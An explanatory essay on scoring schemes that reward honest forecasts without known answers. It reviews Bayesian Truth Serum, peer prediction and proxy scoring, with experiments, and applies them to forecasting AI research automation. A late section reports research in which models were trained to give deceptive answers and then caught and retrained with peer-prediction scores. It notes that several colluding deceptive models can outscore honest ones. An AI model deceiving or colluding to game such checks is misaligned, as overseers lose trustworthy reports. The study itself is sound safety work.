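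Forecasts on a website usually arrive one by one, and the platform can score each forecaster against the next. But nobody comes after the last forecaster, so she has no reason to be honest. The forecaster before her then has no reliable report to be scored against, and the problem can spread back to the start. Miller and colleagues would keep the last three reports secret until all three are in, then score those forecasters in a ring, each against another of the three.

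### What the designer must know

The platform needs the 0.3, the 0.5 and the 0.2 to do the conversion in step 2, and the forecasters have to agree with those figures. The frequency-weighted scheme needs only the share of encouraging signs, but the estimate of that share has to be close. Suppose the platform estimates it at 20% when it is really 29%. A forecaster with a discouraging sign then expects 0.737 / 0.8 = $0.92 for honesty and 0.263 / 0.2 = $1.32 for lying. Every forecaster expects to earn more by being honest only if the estimate falls between 26.3% and 35.5%.

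A site that collects thousands of product ratings can estimate such figures from its records, as Miller and colleagues propose, but a question about AI research in 2028 has no comparable history. As an alternative, they suggest letting forecasters report their own prior beliefs, preferably before they see any evidence. A reviewer can do this before opening a new paper, but someone who follows AI will have been taking in evidence for years before being asked.

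A forecaster may also know something about what the others have seen. Suppose she has a discouraging sign but knows that her colleagues have just read an enthusiastic announcement from the laboratory. The scheme pays her for predicting their reports, so she may earn more by saying "encouraging". Miller and colleagues compare this to the economist Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", who tell the boss what they think the boss believes. They advise asking about several aspects of the question separately, until nothing else a forecaster knows would help her predict the others' reports. A platform would probably struggle to confirm that it had reached that point.

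### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In 2004 the MIT economist Drazen Prelec published a method in *Science* that gets around the need to know the prior. His Bayesian Truth Serum asks everyone for an answer and also for a prediction of what share of people will give each answer. A respondent's score has two parts:

- The *information score* is ln(x̄ / ȳ), where x̄ is the share of people who gave the same answer as she did, and ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.)
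- The *prediction score* is the sum, over all possible answers, of x̄ ln(y / x̄), where y is her own prediction. It is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise.

The prediction score is an ordinary proper scoring rule. The new part is the information score, which rewards "surprisingly common" answers, meaning those more common than the group predicted.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) uses a survey on tax cheating to explain why this favours honesty. People who cheat on their tax returns tend to think cheating is more common than honest taxpayers do, and both groups know this. A cheat therefore expects the average prediction to be too low, because it includes honest taxpayers' lower guesses, and so expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. An honest taxpayer likewise expects "no" to be more common than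 predicted. They can't both be right, but each expects to score best by telling the truth.

In the running example with a very large honest population, people with an encouraging sign predict that 35.5% of reports will be encouraging, and people with a discouraging sign predict 26.3%. The information scores then depend on the true answer:

| | If the true answer is yes | If the true answer is no |
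|---|---|---|
| Share reporting "encouraging" | 50% | 20% |
| Geometric mean prediction of that share | 31% | 28% |
| Information score for "encouraging" | +0.49 | −0.34 |
| Information score for "discouraging" | −0.32 | +0.11 |

A forecaster with an encouraging sign believes yes has a probability of 0.517. She expects 0.517 × 0.49 − 0.483 × 0.34 ≈ +0.09 for honesty and −0.11 for lying. With a discouraging sign, she expects +0.02 for honesty and −0.16 for lying. The platform used none of the probabilities in the example to calculate these scores. It needed only the reports and predictions. (Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to choose an answer rather than to pay people.)

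The guarantee still depends on strong assumptions. Respondents must share a common prior, update it by Bayes' rule and expect everyone else to be honest, and there must be so many of them that no single report matters. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that real surveys are unlikely to meet all these conditions, and they doubt that people even have a "prior" belief unaffected by their own opinion. The theory also implies that everyone who gives the same answer should make the same prediction, but they report that these predictions vary considerably in practice. Lehmann points out that this implication makes the common-prior assumption easy to check with truth-serum data, yet no study he reviewed reported doing so.

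### A version for three people

A platform might find only a few people who know enough about a laboratory to forecast its future, and the truth serum can fail with a group that small. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people, in which a respondent with a favourable sign expects a score of −0.45 for answering honestly and +0.30 for lying. With so few people, the "share" in the formula is calculated from one other person's report plus a correction to avoid zeros.

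Their replacement collects the same two reports but works only for questions with two possible answers. To pay one forecaster, Ann, the platform takes the prediction of a second, Bob, and moves it up if Ann answered "encouraging" or down by the same amount if she answered "discouraging". The size of the move is Bob's prediction or its distance from 100%, whichever is smaller. The platform then uses the quadratic rule to score the result as a forecast of the answer given by a third forecaster, Carol, and separately scores Ann's own prediction of Carol's answer.

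Suppose Bob predicted 26.3%, and Ann's report will change his figure to either 52.7% or zero. If Ann also knew Bob's sign, she would put the chance that Carol says "encouraging" at 32% if her own sign was encouraging and 24.3% if it was discouraging. The first figure is closer to 52.7% and the second is closer to zero. The quadratic rule pays more on average the closer a forecast is to her true belief, so Ann wants the platform to move Bob's figure in the direction of her sign. Averaged over what Bob might have seen, her payment with an encouraging sign is 0.72 for honesty and 0.64 for lying. With a discouraging sign, it is 0.74 for honesty and 0.71 for lying.

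Witkowski and Parkes proved that this works for any group of three or more with a common prior that meets a few mild conditions. Payments are never negative, whereas the original truth serum can impose an unlimited penalty on someone who predicts zero or 100%. According to Lehmann, later variants allow more than two answers or as few as two people, but are usually more complex.

### Equilibria without information

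These results all show that honesty is *an* equilibrium, but the same schemes also have uninformative equilibria, which often pay better. The table compares average pay in the running example. For the three-person method, forecasters who agree on a report are assumed to predict that everyone will make it.

| Scheme | Everyone honest | Everyone says "encouraging" | Everyone says "discouraging" |
|---|---|---|---|
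| Match divided by frequency | $1.09 | $3.45 | $1.41 |
| Peer prediction with the log score | −0.60 | −1.04 | −0.31 |
| Witkowski and Parkes's method | 1.53 | 2 | 2 |

No forecaster gains by departing alone from any of the agreed reports in the table. The truth serum is somewhat better protected against such agreements because its scores add up to zero across a large group. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone else will too, each person scores zero. Honest forecasters also average zero, but they have to do the research first.

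When a payment depends on only one other report and there are two possible reports, no choice of payment amounts removes the problem. Honesty can be an equilibrium only if matching the reference forecaster's report pays more than not matching it, whichever report that is. Honest forecasters sometimes disagree, so on average they earn less than forecasters who all give the report with the higher payment for a match.

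A platform with more participants can do better by comparing each report with several others. For example, it can pay most for agreeing with a majority but little when everyone agrees. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to modify peer prediction, partly through the choice of scoring rule, so that the honest equilibrium pays more than any other. Other designs compare answers across many questions.

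Miller and colleagues had proposed simpler defences. The platform can choose reference forecasters at random after the reports are in, which makes private deals harder. But this doesn't stop forecasters from all agreeing to report "discouraging", which works whoever is chosen. The platform can also make forecasters fund each other's payments, so that the group as a whole can't make money by colluding. Colluders would still avoid the work of forecasting, and honest forecasters would on average earn nothing for doing it.

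### What happened when people played for money

People might be honest anyway, because they can't easily coordinate or because they prefer to tell the truth. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Trick or Treat* with almost 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

They presented peer prediction as a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70% are. The rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks all of them what they got and pays them according to their claims. The instructions made clear that players could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check.

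Players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw the payment table and a summary of the others' past claims. Each received $1 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

In the first version, claiming M&M's paid $1.50 if a randomly chosen partner claimed the same and 10 cents if not. Claiming gummy bears paid $1.20 for a match and 30 cents otherwise. Honest groups would average 91 cents. In 8% of groups at the start and about 46% by the end, everyone claimed M&M's regardless of what they had received. No more than about 5% of groups ended up honest. The researchers then changed the payments to make collusion harder or less attractive.

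| Payment rule | Honest groups would average | If everyone makes the same claim | What players did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, M&M's match pays more | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of groups settled on M&M's |
| Three players, both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% of groups settled on gummy bears |
| Four players, unanimous claims unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | No group settled on honesty; over half the players claimed almost at random |
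| Four players, unanimous claims pay little | $0.50 | $0.15 | No group settled on honesty; under 2% settled on M&M's |
| Playing alone for a flat fee | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

The second version should have made it harder to coordinate, because claiming either sweet paid the same. But gummy bears made up 55% of the sweets, and players said afterwards that they had used this to guess what the others would claim. The two four-player rules stopped nearly all the groups from settling on a single claim, but produced no honest groups, although 16% to 20% of individual players were honest throughout.

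The comparison with flat pay is the most damaging result for peer prediction, but also the least fair. Reading the name of a sweet off a screen takes no effort, so the flat fee didn't have to motivate anyone. Forecasting AI progress takes hours of work, and a flat fee gives forecasters no reason to do it. Players also stayed in fixed groups for many rounds, so they could learn each other's habits, and the researchers wanted to see a version that reshuffled partners every round.

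The gummy-bear result seems more worrying for forecasting. Players settled on the same report without talking, because it was the more frequent one. In the running example, the more frequent report is "discouraging", and on most questions about dramatic change, forecasters could easily guess that the usual answer is "not yet".

### Tests of the truth serum

Experiments with the truth serum have gone better. Gao, Mao and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment designed to evaluate incentives of this kind, an anonymous survey about questionable research practices that drew 2,155 responses from psychologists at American universities. One group learned that the size of a donation to a charity of their choice would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the truth serum. For the other group, the donation didn't depend on their answers.

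In the truth-serum group, 35.0% admitted to presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 27.0% in the other group. Stopping data collection early because the desired result had appeared was admitted by 22.5% and 15.6%, respectively. Admissions of falsifying data were also higher in the truth-serum group, at 1.7% compared with 0.6%, but a difference that size could be chance. The incentive made little difference for most of the ten practices.

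Nobody could check the psychologists' answers. Weaver and Prelec avoided this problem by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, including 24 that did not exist. In the truth-serum group, the top-scoring third won $25 each, while in the control group the winners were chosen by lot. People in the truth-serum group claimed to recognise about as many real items as the control group but fewer fake ones. This held even when the researchers offered 10 cents for every item a person claimed to know. The formula also penalised people for claiming fake items, although its inputs did not include which items were fake.

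In another of their experiments, Lehmann reports, people deciding about real money gave 44% of their earnings to charity. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, or 47% with the truth serum. Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee found a weaker effect in their experiment, where 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one. The truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

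Lehmann doubts that most of this is evidence for the formula. Participants usually heard only that honesty would maximise their score, and sometimes also that an MIT professor had invented the method and published it in *Science*. He calls this the "intimidation method" and thinks it works well, but it would work equally well if the researchers calculated no scores. It may also deceive participants, since honesty maximises a person's expected score only if the others are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. His main exception is another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, in which participants saw their scores without any explanation. They claimed fewer fake items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments themselves.

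None of these experiments involved forecasting. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists political forecasting among the method's applications, as part of a project funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The one forecasting test in Lehmann's discussion of the truth serum was about American football. Even participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts, and a second run of the study gave similar results.

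## Comparing answers across many questions

A platform that asks only one question cannot tell forecasters who have agreed to say "discouraging" from forecasters who have seen discouraging signs. If it asks many similar questions, it can also compare Ann's answer to one question with Bob's answer to another. The answers of forecasters who report evidence match more often on the same question than on different ones, while the answers of those who have agreed to say "discouraging" always match in both comparisons.

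Suppose the platform asks the question from the running example about fifty laboratories, with the same probabilities for each, and that for now the fifty answers are independent.

### Paying for agreement above the usual rate

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published the basic scheme in 2013. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, set it out in three steps:

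1. Ann and Bob each answer at least two questions. They share at least one, and there are at least three in all.
2. On a shared question, the platform pays each of them $1 if their reports match.
3. The platform then picks another question that Ann answered and a different one that Bob answered, and takes back $1 if those two reports match.

Neither forecaster knows which questions the platform will use for which step. If both are honest, they agree on a shared question with probability

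0.3 × (0.5² + 0.5²) + 0.7 × (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.626,

and across different questions with probability 0.29² + 0.71² = 0.588. The margin of 0.038 is their average pay.

| What Ann and Bob do | Agree on a shared question | Agree across different questions | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 cents |
| Both always say "discouraging" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Ann is honest, Bob always says "discouraging" | 71% | 71% | 0 |
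| Both report the opposite of what they saw | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 cents |
| Only Bob reports the opposite | 37.4% | 41.2% | −3.8 cents |

The platform doesn't need to know that 29% of signs are encouraging, because step 3 corrects for it. If Ann sees an encouraging sign and says so, she has a 35.5% chance of matching an honest Bob on the same question and a 29% chance on a different one, so she earns 6.5 cents on average. If she said "discouraging" instead, she would lose 6.5 cents on average. When she sees a discouraging sign, she earns an average of 2.7 cents by reporting it honestly and loses the same amount by lying.

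Shnayder and colleagues give a short proof of the guarantee for questions with two possible answers. As long as two forecasters' honest answers tend to agree, they earn more on average when both are honest than with any other pair of strategies, except that they earn the same if both always report the opposite answer.

But the reward is small compared with how much it varies. Ann's pay for one shared question has a standard deviation of about 69 cents. The platform would have to stake about $26 on each comparison to justify a dollar's worth of research. Ann would also need to answer about 330 shared questions before her expected total pay exceeded its standard deviation.

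### Reports on a scale

Forecasters usually give probabilities. If a platform sorts these into five bands, answers in neighbouring bands will be correlated, and paying only for exact matches then lets forecasters collude in a new way. For example, two people who grade essays from one to five and often differ by a single grade can earn more by agreeing to report every "two" as a "one".

Exact matching is safe when one student's grade makes every different grade less likely than usual from a second student grading the same work. Shnayder and colleagues checked how often this condition holds in 325,523 grades that students on a large online-course platform gave each other, covering 104 assignment questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

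Their own scheme, Correlated Agreement, counts two reports as matching if they occur together more often than chance. For each pair of possible signs i and j, it uses

Δ(i, j) = P(i and j) − P(i) × P(j),

where P(i and j) is the probability that Ann sees i and Bob sees j on the same question. The pair scores 1 if Δ is positive and 0 otherwise. As before, the platform pays the score on a shared question minus the score across different ones.

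When everyone reports honestly, their average score is the sum of the positive entries in Δ, and no combination of strategies can score higher. Each row and column of Δ adds up to zero, so anyone who answers without looking at the question scores zero on average, which is less than under universal honesty. Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. Other strategies can still tie with honesty. If "ape" and "monkey" tend to go with the same answers from a colleague, someone who calls every ape a monkey loses nothing. Signs overlapped in this way in roughly half of the 104 grading questions.

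The platform must know which entries of Δ are positive. It can estimate this from the reports, but the guarantee is then only approximate, and the number of questions needed grows with the cube of the number of possible reports.

### Kong's determinant scheme

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a payment that requires no such knowledge. For questions with C possible answers:

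1. The platform divides the questions into two sets of at least C questions each.
2. For each set, it draws up a C × C table, M₁ or M₂, that counts how often each of Ann's answers occurred with each of Bob's.
3. It pays Ann det(M₁) × det(M₂), where det is the determinant. With more than two forecasters, it adds up this amount over all her colleagues.

With two possible answers, the determinant is the number of questions on which both said "encouraging" times the number on which both said "discouraging", minus the product of the two disagreement counts. If Ann always gives the same answer, one row of each table is empty and she earns zero. If she reports the opposite of her sign 10% of the time, the expected value of each determinant is multiplied by 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.8, and her expected pay by 0.8² = 0.64. No rule for misreporting can raise this factor above 1.

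Honesty therefore maximises Ann's expected pay whatever strategy Bob follows, which is close to the dominance that a check against outside facts provides. If Bob is honest and his signs are informative about hers, Ann expects to earn strictly more by being honest than by any other strategy except swapping the labels. Forecasters also expect to earn at least as much when everyone is honest as under any other combination of strategies. But if Bob always says "discouraging", Ann earns zero whatever she does and has no reason to look for a sign. The theorem doesn't need a common prior, but it assumes that the questions look alike in advance and are independent, that each forecaster treats them all the same way, and that the forecasters don't communicate.

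The minimum is 2C questions, or four when there are two possible answers. With only four, honest forecasters in the running example would receive nothing about 97% of the time and a gain or loss of $1 otherwise, for an average of about a seventh of a cent. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, derived a version of the payment with the lowest possible variance for any fixed number of questions. They also proved that, with two possible answers, no scheme with this kind of guarantee can work on three questions or fewer, and that on four or five Kong's is the only one, apart from changes of scale. (Dasgupta and Ghosh manage with three because they assume that honest signs tend to agree.)

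Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proved that the minimum number of questions is 2C, where C is the number of possible answers to each question, so a platform that sorts probabilities into ten bands needs at least twenty questions. Everyone must also use the same scale. If Ann rates laboratories from one to five and Bob answers yes or no, every scheme of this kind with a finite number of questions pays Ann zero on average.

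### Scoring a forecast as if the answer were known

All these payments depend on how strongly two people's reports are correlated, which isn't the same as accuracy. Surrogate scoring rules aim to give a forecaster the score she would have received against the true answer. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) treats another forecaster's report as a noisy measurement of that answer and corrects for its errors.

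Let e₁ be the chance that the colleague says "discouraging" when the answer is yes, and e₀ the chance that he says "encouraging" when it is no. If a report of p would score S(p, yes) or S(p, no) under an ordinary proper scoring rule, the forecaster receives

- ((1 − e₀) S(p, yes) − e₁ S(p, no)) / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if he says "encouraging";
- ((1 − e₁) S(p, no) − e₀ S(p, yes)) / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if he says "discouraging".

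In the running example, e₁ is 0.5 and e₀ is 0.2. Under the $10 quadratic rule used earlier for random checks, a forecaster who says 21% earns $3.76 if the true answer is yes and $9.56 if it is no. Under the surrogate rule, she earns $13.43 if the colleague says "discouraging" and loses $5.91 if he says "encouraging". When the true answer is no, he says "discouraging" 80% of the time, so her expected payment is 0.8 × $13.43 − 0.2 × $5.91 = $9.56. When it is yes, he gives each answer half the time, so her expected payment is $3.76. These match the payments under the quadratic rule, but individual payments vary much more.

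The platform can estimate the error rates from three frequencies: how often one forecaster says "encouraging" (29%), how often two say it about the same laboratory (10.3%), and how often three do (4.3%). These frequencies, together with outside knowledge of whether yes or no is the more common true answer, are enough to recover the 0.3, the 0.5 and the 0.2.

With enough questions and forecasters, a forecaster's expected score gets arbitrarily close to what it would be if she were scored against the true answers. Reporting honestly is then her best strategy whatever the others do, provided that their reports carry some information and everyone treats all questions alike. The theorem also requires that forecasters' errors be independent given the true answer, and that each person's error rates be the same on every question.

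In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2023) applied the method to 14 sets of real human forecasts. Its scores reflected forecasters' true accuracy better than those of other schemes that work without the answers. This is good evidence that the method can identify the better forecasters in a group, but weaker evidence about whether people would be honest if their pay depended on their scores.

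### Why reports cannot rule out swapped labels

The platform cannot do without the one outside fact. Suppose it sees exactly the three frequencies above. The running example would explain them, with AI doing most of the research at 30% of the laboratories and forecasters reporting honestly. Liu and Chen point out that every such explanation has a mirror image. Here, the mirror image is that AI does most of the research at 70% of the laboratories, forecasters see an encouraging sign at 80% of those and at 50% of the rest, and all of them report the opposite of what they saw. Both explanations produce the same reports, however many questions the platform asks.

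No cleverer payment rule can make honest answers pay more than answers with the labels swapped. Kong's later paper includes a short proof for any scheme in which distorting one's answers never raises one's expected pay. Swapping the labels can't raise Ann's expected pay, and neither can swapping them back, so both ways of reporting must pay the same on average.

Shnayder and colleagues doubt that people would swap labels on purpose, since they would have to coordinate and would gain nothing. But forecasters who fear rapid automation could swap them by accident if they read "discouraging" as "bad news". Clearer wording should prevent that, and a platform can also mix in some questions with known answers. For a disputed term, however, people may disagree about whether more than half of the answers are yes.

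### Whether AI questions fit the theorems

Forecasters can tell fifty AI laboratories apart before doing any research. Suppose half are famous and half obscure, and every forecaster answers "encouraging" for only the famous ones. Their answers would then match on every shared question and on about half of the pairs of different questions. They would earn 50 cents a question without doing any work, compared with 3.8 cents for honest research. Under Kong's scheme, the shortcut would pay about 175 times as much as honesty. A platform using surrogate scores would estimate the forecasters' error rate at zero because they never disagree.

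Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem, which also arises when students grade essays by their length. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if reports based on the evidence the platform wants are more strongly correlated than reports based on any easier cue. An enthusiastic press release would be as good a cue as fame.

The answers aren't independent either. Laboratories use similar methods and hire each other's staff, so if AI can do most of the research at one by 2028, it probably can at others. If all fifty answers must be the same, honest forecasters agree 62.6% of the time across different questions, just as they do on the same question, so the reward for honesty disappears. If the correlation between the answers is 0.5, the reward halves to 1.9 cents.

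Some forecasters will also treat some questions differently from others. An employee of one laboratory could be honest about the other 49 and lie about her own. Under the first scheme, that lie would cost her about 5 cents if her sign was discouraging. Liu and Chen proved that if forecasters can vary their strategy from question to question, no scheme based only on reports can make honesty strictly the best strategy regardless of what the others do.

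The theorems apply much better to small, repetitive judgements. An auditor could take 500 records of research tasks, remove the names, shuffle the records and ask several graders whether an AI system did most of the work in each. Someone would still have to decide what share of the tasks counts as "most".

### Training and testing language models

Even where the questions suit these mechanisms, people have to understand how honest answers improve their scores. Lehmann could not yet recommend any of the mechanisms for science, policy or business because the evidence for them was sparse and weak, which he attributed mainly to their complexity. Few forecasters could see that a product of two determinants rewards truthful answers. A language model in training doesn't need to understand the formula, because the training procedure adjusts the model toward whatever scores well.

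Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried this with a score that works on written answers. They adapted it from a one-question mechanism by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu and applied it to 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. For each question:

1. Several models, the participants, write answers.
2. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, the target.
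3. The expert reads another participant's answer, the source, and estimates the target's probability again.
4. The source scores log P(target given source) − log P(target), averaged over all targets and experts.

If the expert knew the probabilities in the running example, a source that said "encouraging" would score +0.20 when the target said the same and −0.10 when it didn't. The expert only has to judge how likely a piece of text is, which any language model can do without knowing the right answer.

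Qiu and colleagues proved that if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium under this score and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. If their priors differ, the result holds approximately when the pool of participants and experts is large and varied enough.

The training experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The researchers first made it less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when a judge model rated the answers directly, even though one of the judges was about fifty times the size of the expert.

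Qiu and colleagues next tested whether the scores could tell honest answers from deceptive ones by the same model. A judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction generally worked better as the size gap grew, including at gaps of more than a hundredfold. They explain that a weaker expert relies more on the source because it can work out less of the target's answer alone, so an honest source helps it more and a misleading one does more damage.

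The pattern was not smooth. When participants were versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a Qwen expert with 0.5 billion parameters scored the honest one higher on 80% of questions, and a Qwen expert with 3 billion did so on only 44%. A further test measured how well the scores tracked whether an answer was correct, with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Correlation of peer prediction score with correctness | Correlation of judge's rating with correctness |
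|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, as Qiu and colleagues note, but the change of sign matters because it means that, with the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Users of the method would therefore need to test several experts on questions with known answers before trusting one on the rest, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

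Most of the deception in these tests came from instructions in the prompt, but the advantage of small experts also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. Later work extends the approach to other training problems. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies it to reasoning, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian Truth Serum to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear.

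The theorems cover the case where one model deceives and the rest are honest, and collusion remains a weak point. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

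How well the method worked also depended heavily on the subject. Average scores and average accuracy correlated at 0.80 across mathematics topics, and the figures for biology and physics were similar. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher-scoring answers tended to be less accurate. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' prior beliefs differ less in the sciences. A dispute over what counts as most of a laboratory's research seems closer to a humanities question.

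## Scoring one group of forecasters against another

A platform can reward forecasters more the closer their forecasts are to those of a separate group of skilled forecasters. Lehmann suggests that simple rules like this would be easier to test and apply. But this rule lacks a strong theoretical guarantee, so honesty may not be a forecaster's best policy, even if everyone else is honest.

### Two versions of the rule

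In proxy scoring, the platform takes an ordinary scoring rule and puts an aggregate of other people's forecasts where the outcome would go. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when this is safe. With the $10 quadratic rule used earlier, a forecaster who reports p earns

$10 × (1 − (p − r)²),

where r is the aggregate. The platform can pay her the same day. (A self-resolving market does something similar with a later forecast in the same market.)

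Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, divides forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate and scores each forecaster on how close they come to the other group's median. Suppose the five members of group B say 15%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 70%, so their median is 30%. In group A, Ann says 40% and earns $9.90, while Carol says 52% and earns $9.52. The member of group B who said 70% could have said 99% without changing anyone's pay in group A, so one careless or dishonest person has little influence.

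### When the best report is an honest one

If Ann expects the other group's figure to average m, her expected pay is

$10 × (1 − (p − m)² − v),

where v is the variance of that figure. She can't affect v, so her best report is p = m. The rule therefore pays her for saying what she expects the other group to say, which is her own belief only if she expects their figure to equal it on average. Witkowski and colleagues call an aggregate with this property unbiased, and they proved that the quadratic version rewards honesty exactly when the aggregate is unbiased.

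In the running example, whether this holds depends on how much the other group knows. The table assumes that the other group's members are honest and, if there are several, that they pool their signs perfectly.

| Reference group | Best report after an encouraging sign | Best report after a discouraging sign |
|---|---|---|
| One colleague | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 12 people who pool their signs | 0.43 | 0.25 |
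| 50 people who pool their signs | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| *Her own belief* | *0.52* | *0.21* |

Fifty people who have pooled their signs almost know the answer. Ann expects them to forecast nearly 100% if the answer is yes and nearly 0% if it is no, and the average of those two forecasts, weighted by her own probabilities of yes and no, is her own belief. A single colleague has probably seen a discouraging sign, so predicting his forecast instead pulls her report back toward the 0.3 that everybody started with.

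Under reciprocal scoring, however, the other group is guessing too. Suppose two groups of 12 have each pooled their signs. Each expects the other's honest figure to be only 61% as far from 0.3 as its own, so it moves its report toward 0.3. Because the other group does the same, each has a reason to move again, until both report 0.3 whatever they have seen. In the general version of this result, which Lehmann cites, a platform that pays people for matching each other can learn at most what they all know they have in common. With groups of 50, each round of second-guessing removes only about 3.5% of the distance from 0.3, so halving it would take 20 rounds. In practice, the method relies on the fact that few people reason that far.

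Karger and colleagues give two arguments for expecting forecasters to answer honestly. In the first, three people must say how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium. But if one of them always does the careful work and the others know it, and if all of them expect careful work to lead to the same number, 500 million is the only equilibrium left. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* makes the same argument using the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people choose when they have to match each other without talking. If everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the accurate answer is the one to choose.

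Their second argument is a formal model in which a forecaster cares somewhat about the truth as well as the prize. She reports her best estimate, and a larger prize leads her to do more research. But the model assumes that forecasters start with no shared idea of where the answer lies. If they do share a starting point, a larger prize also makes their reports less candid, because they can match one another by staying close to it. In the running example, they all start at 0.3. If each works alone and cares equally about the truth and about matching the average, one with an encouraging sign will report 0.41. If matching the average matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she will report 0.32.

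### Choosing the aggregate

A plain average of forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal chances of each, and two people each privately see a different flip. If both see heads, each puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 68%, so their average is also 68%, but someone who had seen both flips would put it at 76%. Witkowski and colleagues therefore move the average, a, further from 50% by replacing it with a² / (a² + (1 − a)²), which turns 60% into 69%.

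They tested this on 5,728 forecasts by 426 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Given two forecasters and 30 questions, proxy scores identified the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time without using any outcomes, compared with an estimated 82% for scores based on 30 outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome-based scores, probably because luck affects them less.

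In *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, Hege and Kutyniok (2026) applied the idea to language models. They found that scoring a model against an aggregate of other models' forecasts, pushed toward 0 or 1, predicted its future accuracy almost as well as scoring it against outcomes. Simple means and medians could perform poorly as the aggregate, which is a concern for reciprocal scoring because it uses the median. Like the test of surrogate scores, both of these tests reused existing forecasts, so they provide little evidence about whether forecasters are honest when money is at stake.

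### A randomized comparison

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive directly in June 2021. They recruited 1,479 people online and kept the 1,284 who passed their checks. Each person predicted ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 deaths in India. Everyone received $5 and had a chance of winning $100, but how they could win it depended on which of three groups they were randomly assigned to. The table shows errors in standard deviations relative to the average of the group without an incentive, so lower is better.

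| Group | People | Who won $100 | Median error, best guess | Median error, full range of forecasts | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | 433 | Five people drawn by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | The five closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | The five closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |

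Reciprocal scoring and ordinary scoring both clearly improved accuracy. They did equally well on best guesses, but ordinary scoring did somewhat better when each person's high and low estimates were also included, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

The third group, however, was scored against a panel of 17 superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of earlier tournaments, rather than against an equal group. The panel members were themselves competing to be closest to the actual outcomes. The experiment therefore tested proxy scoring against an elite panel, and Lehmann also notes that it departs from the core idea of two equal groups. On an unanswerable question, nobody could judge the panel's forecasts against the actual outcome.

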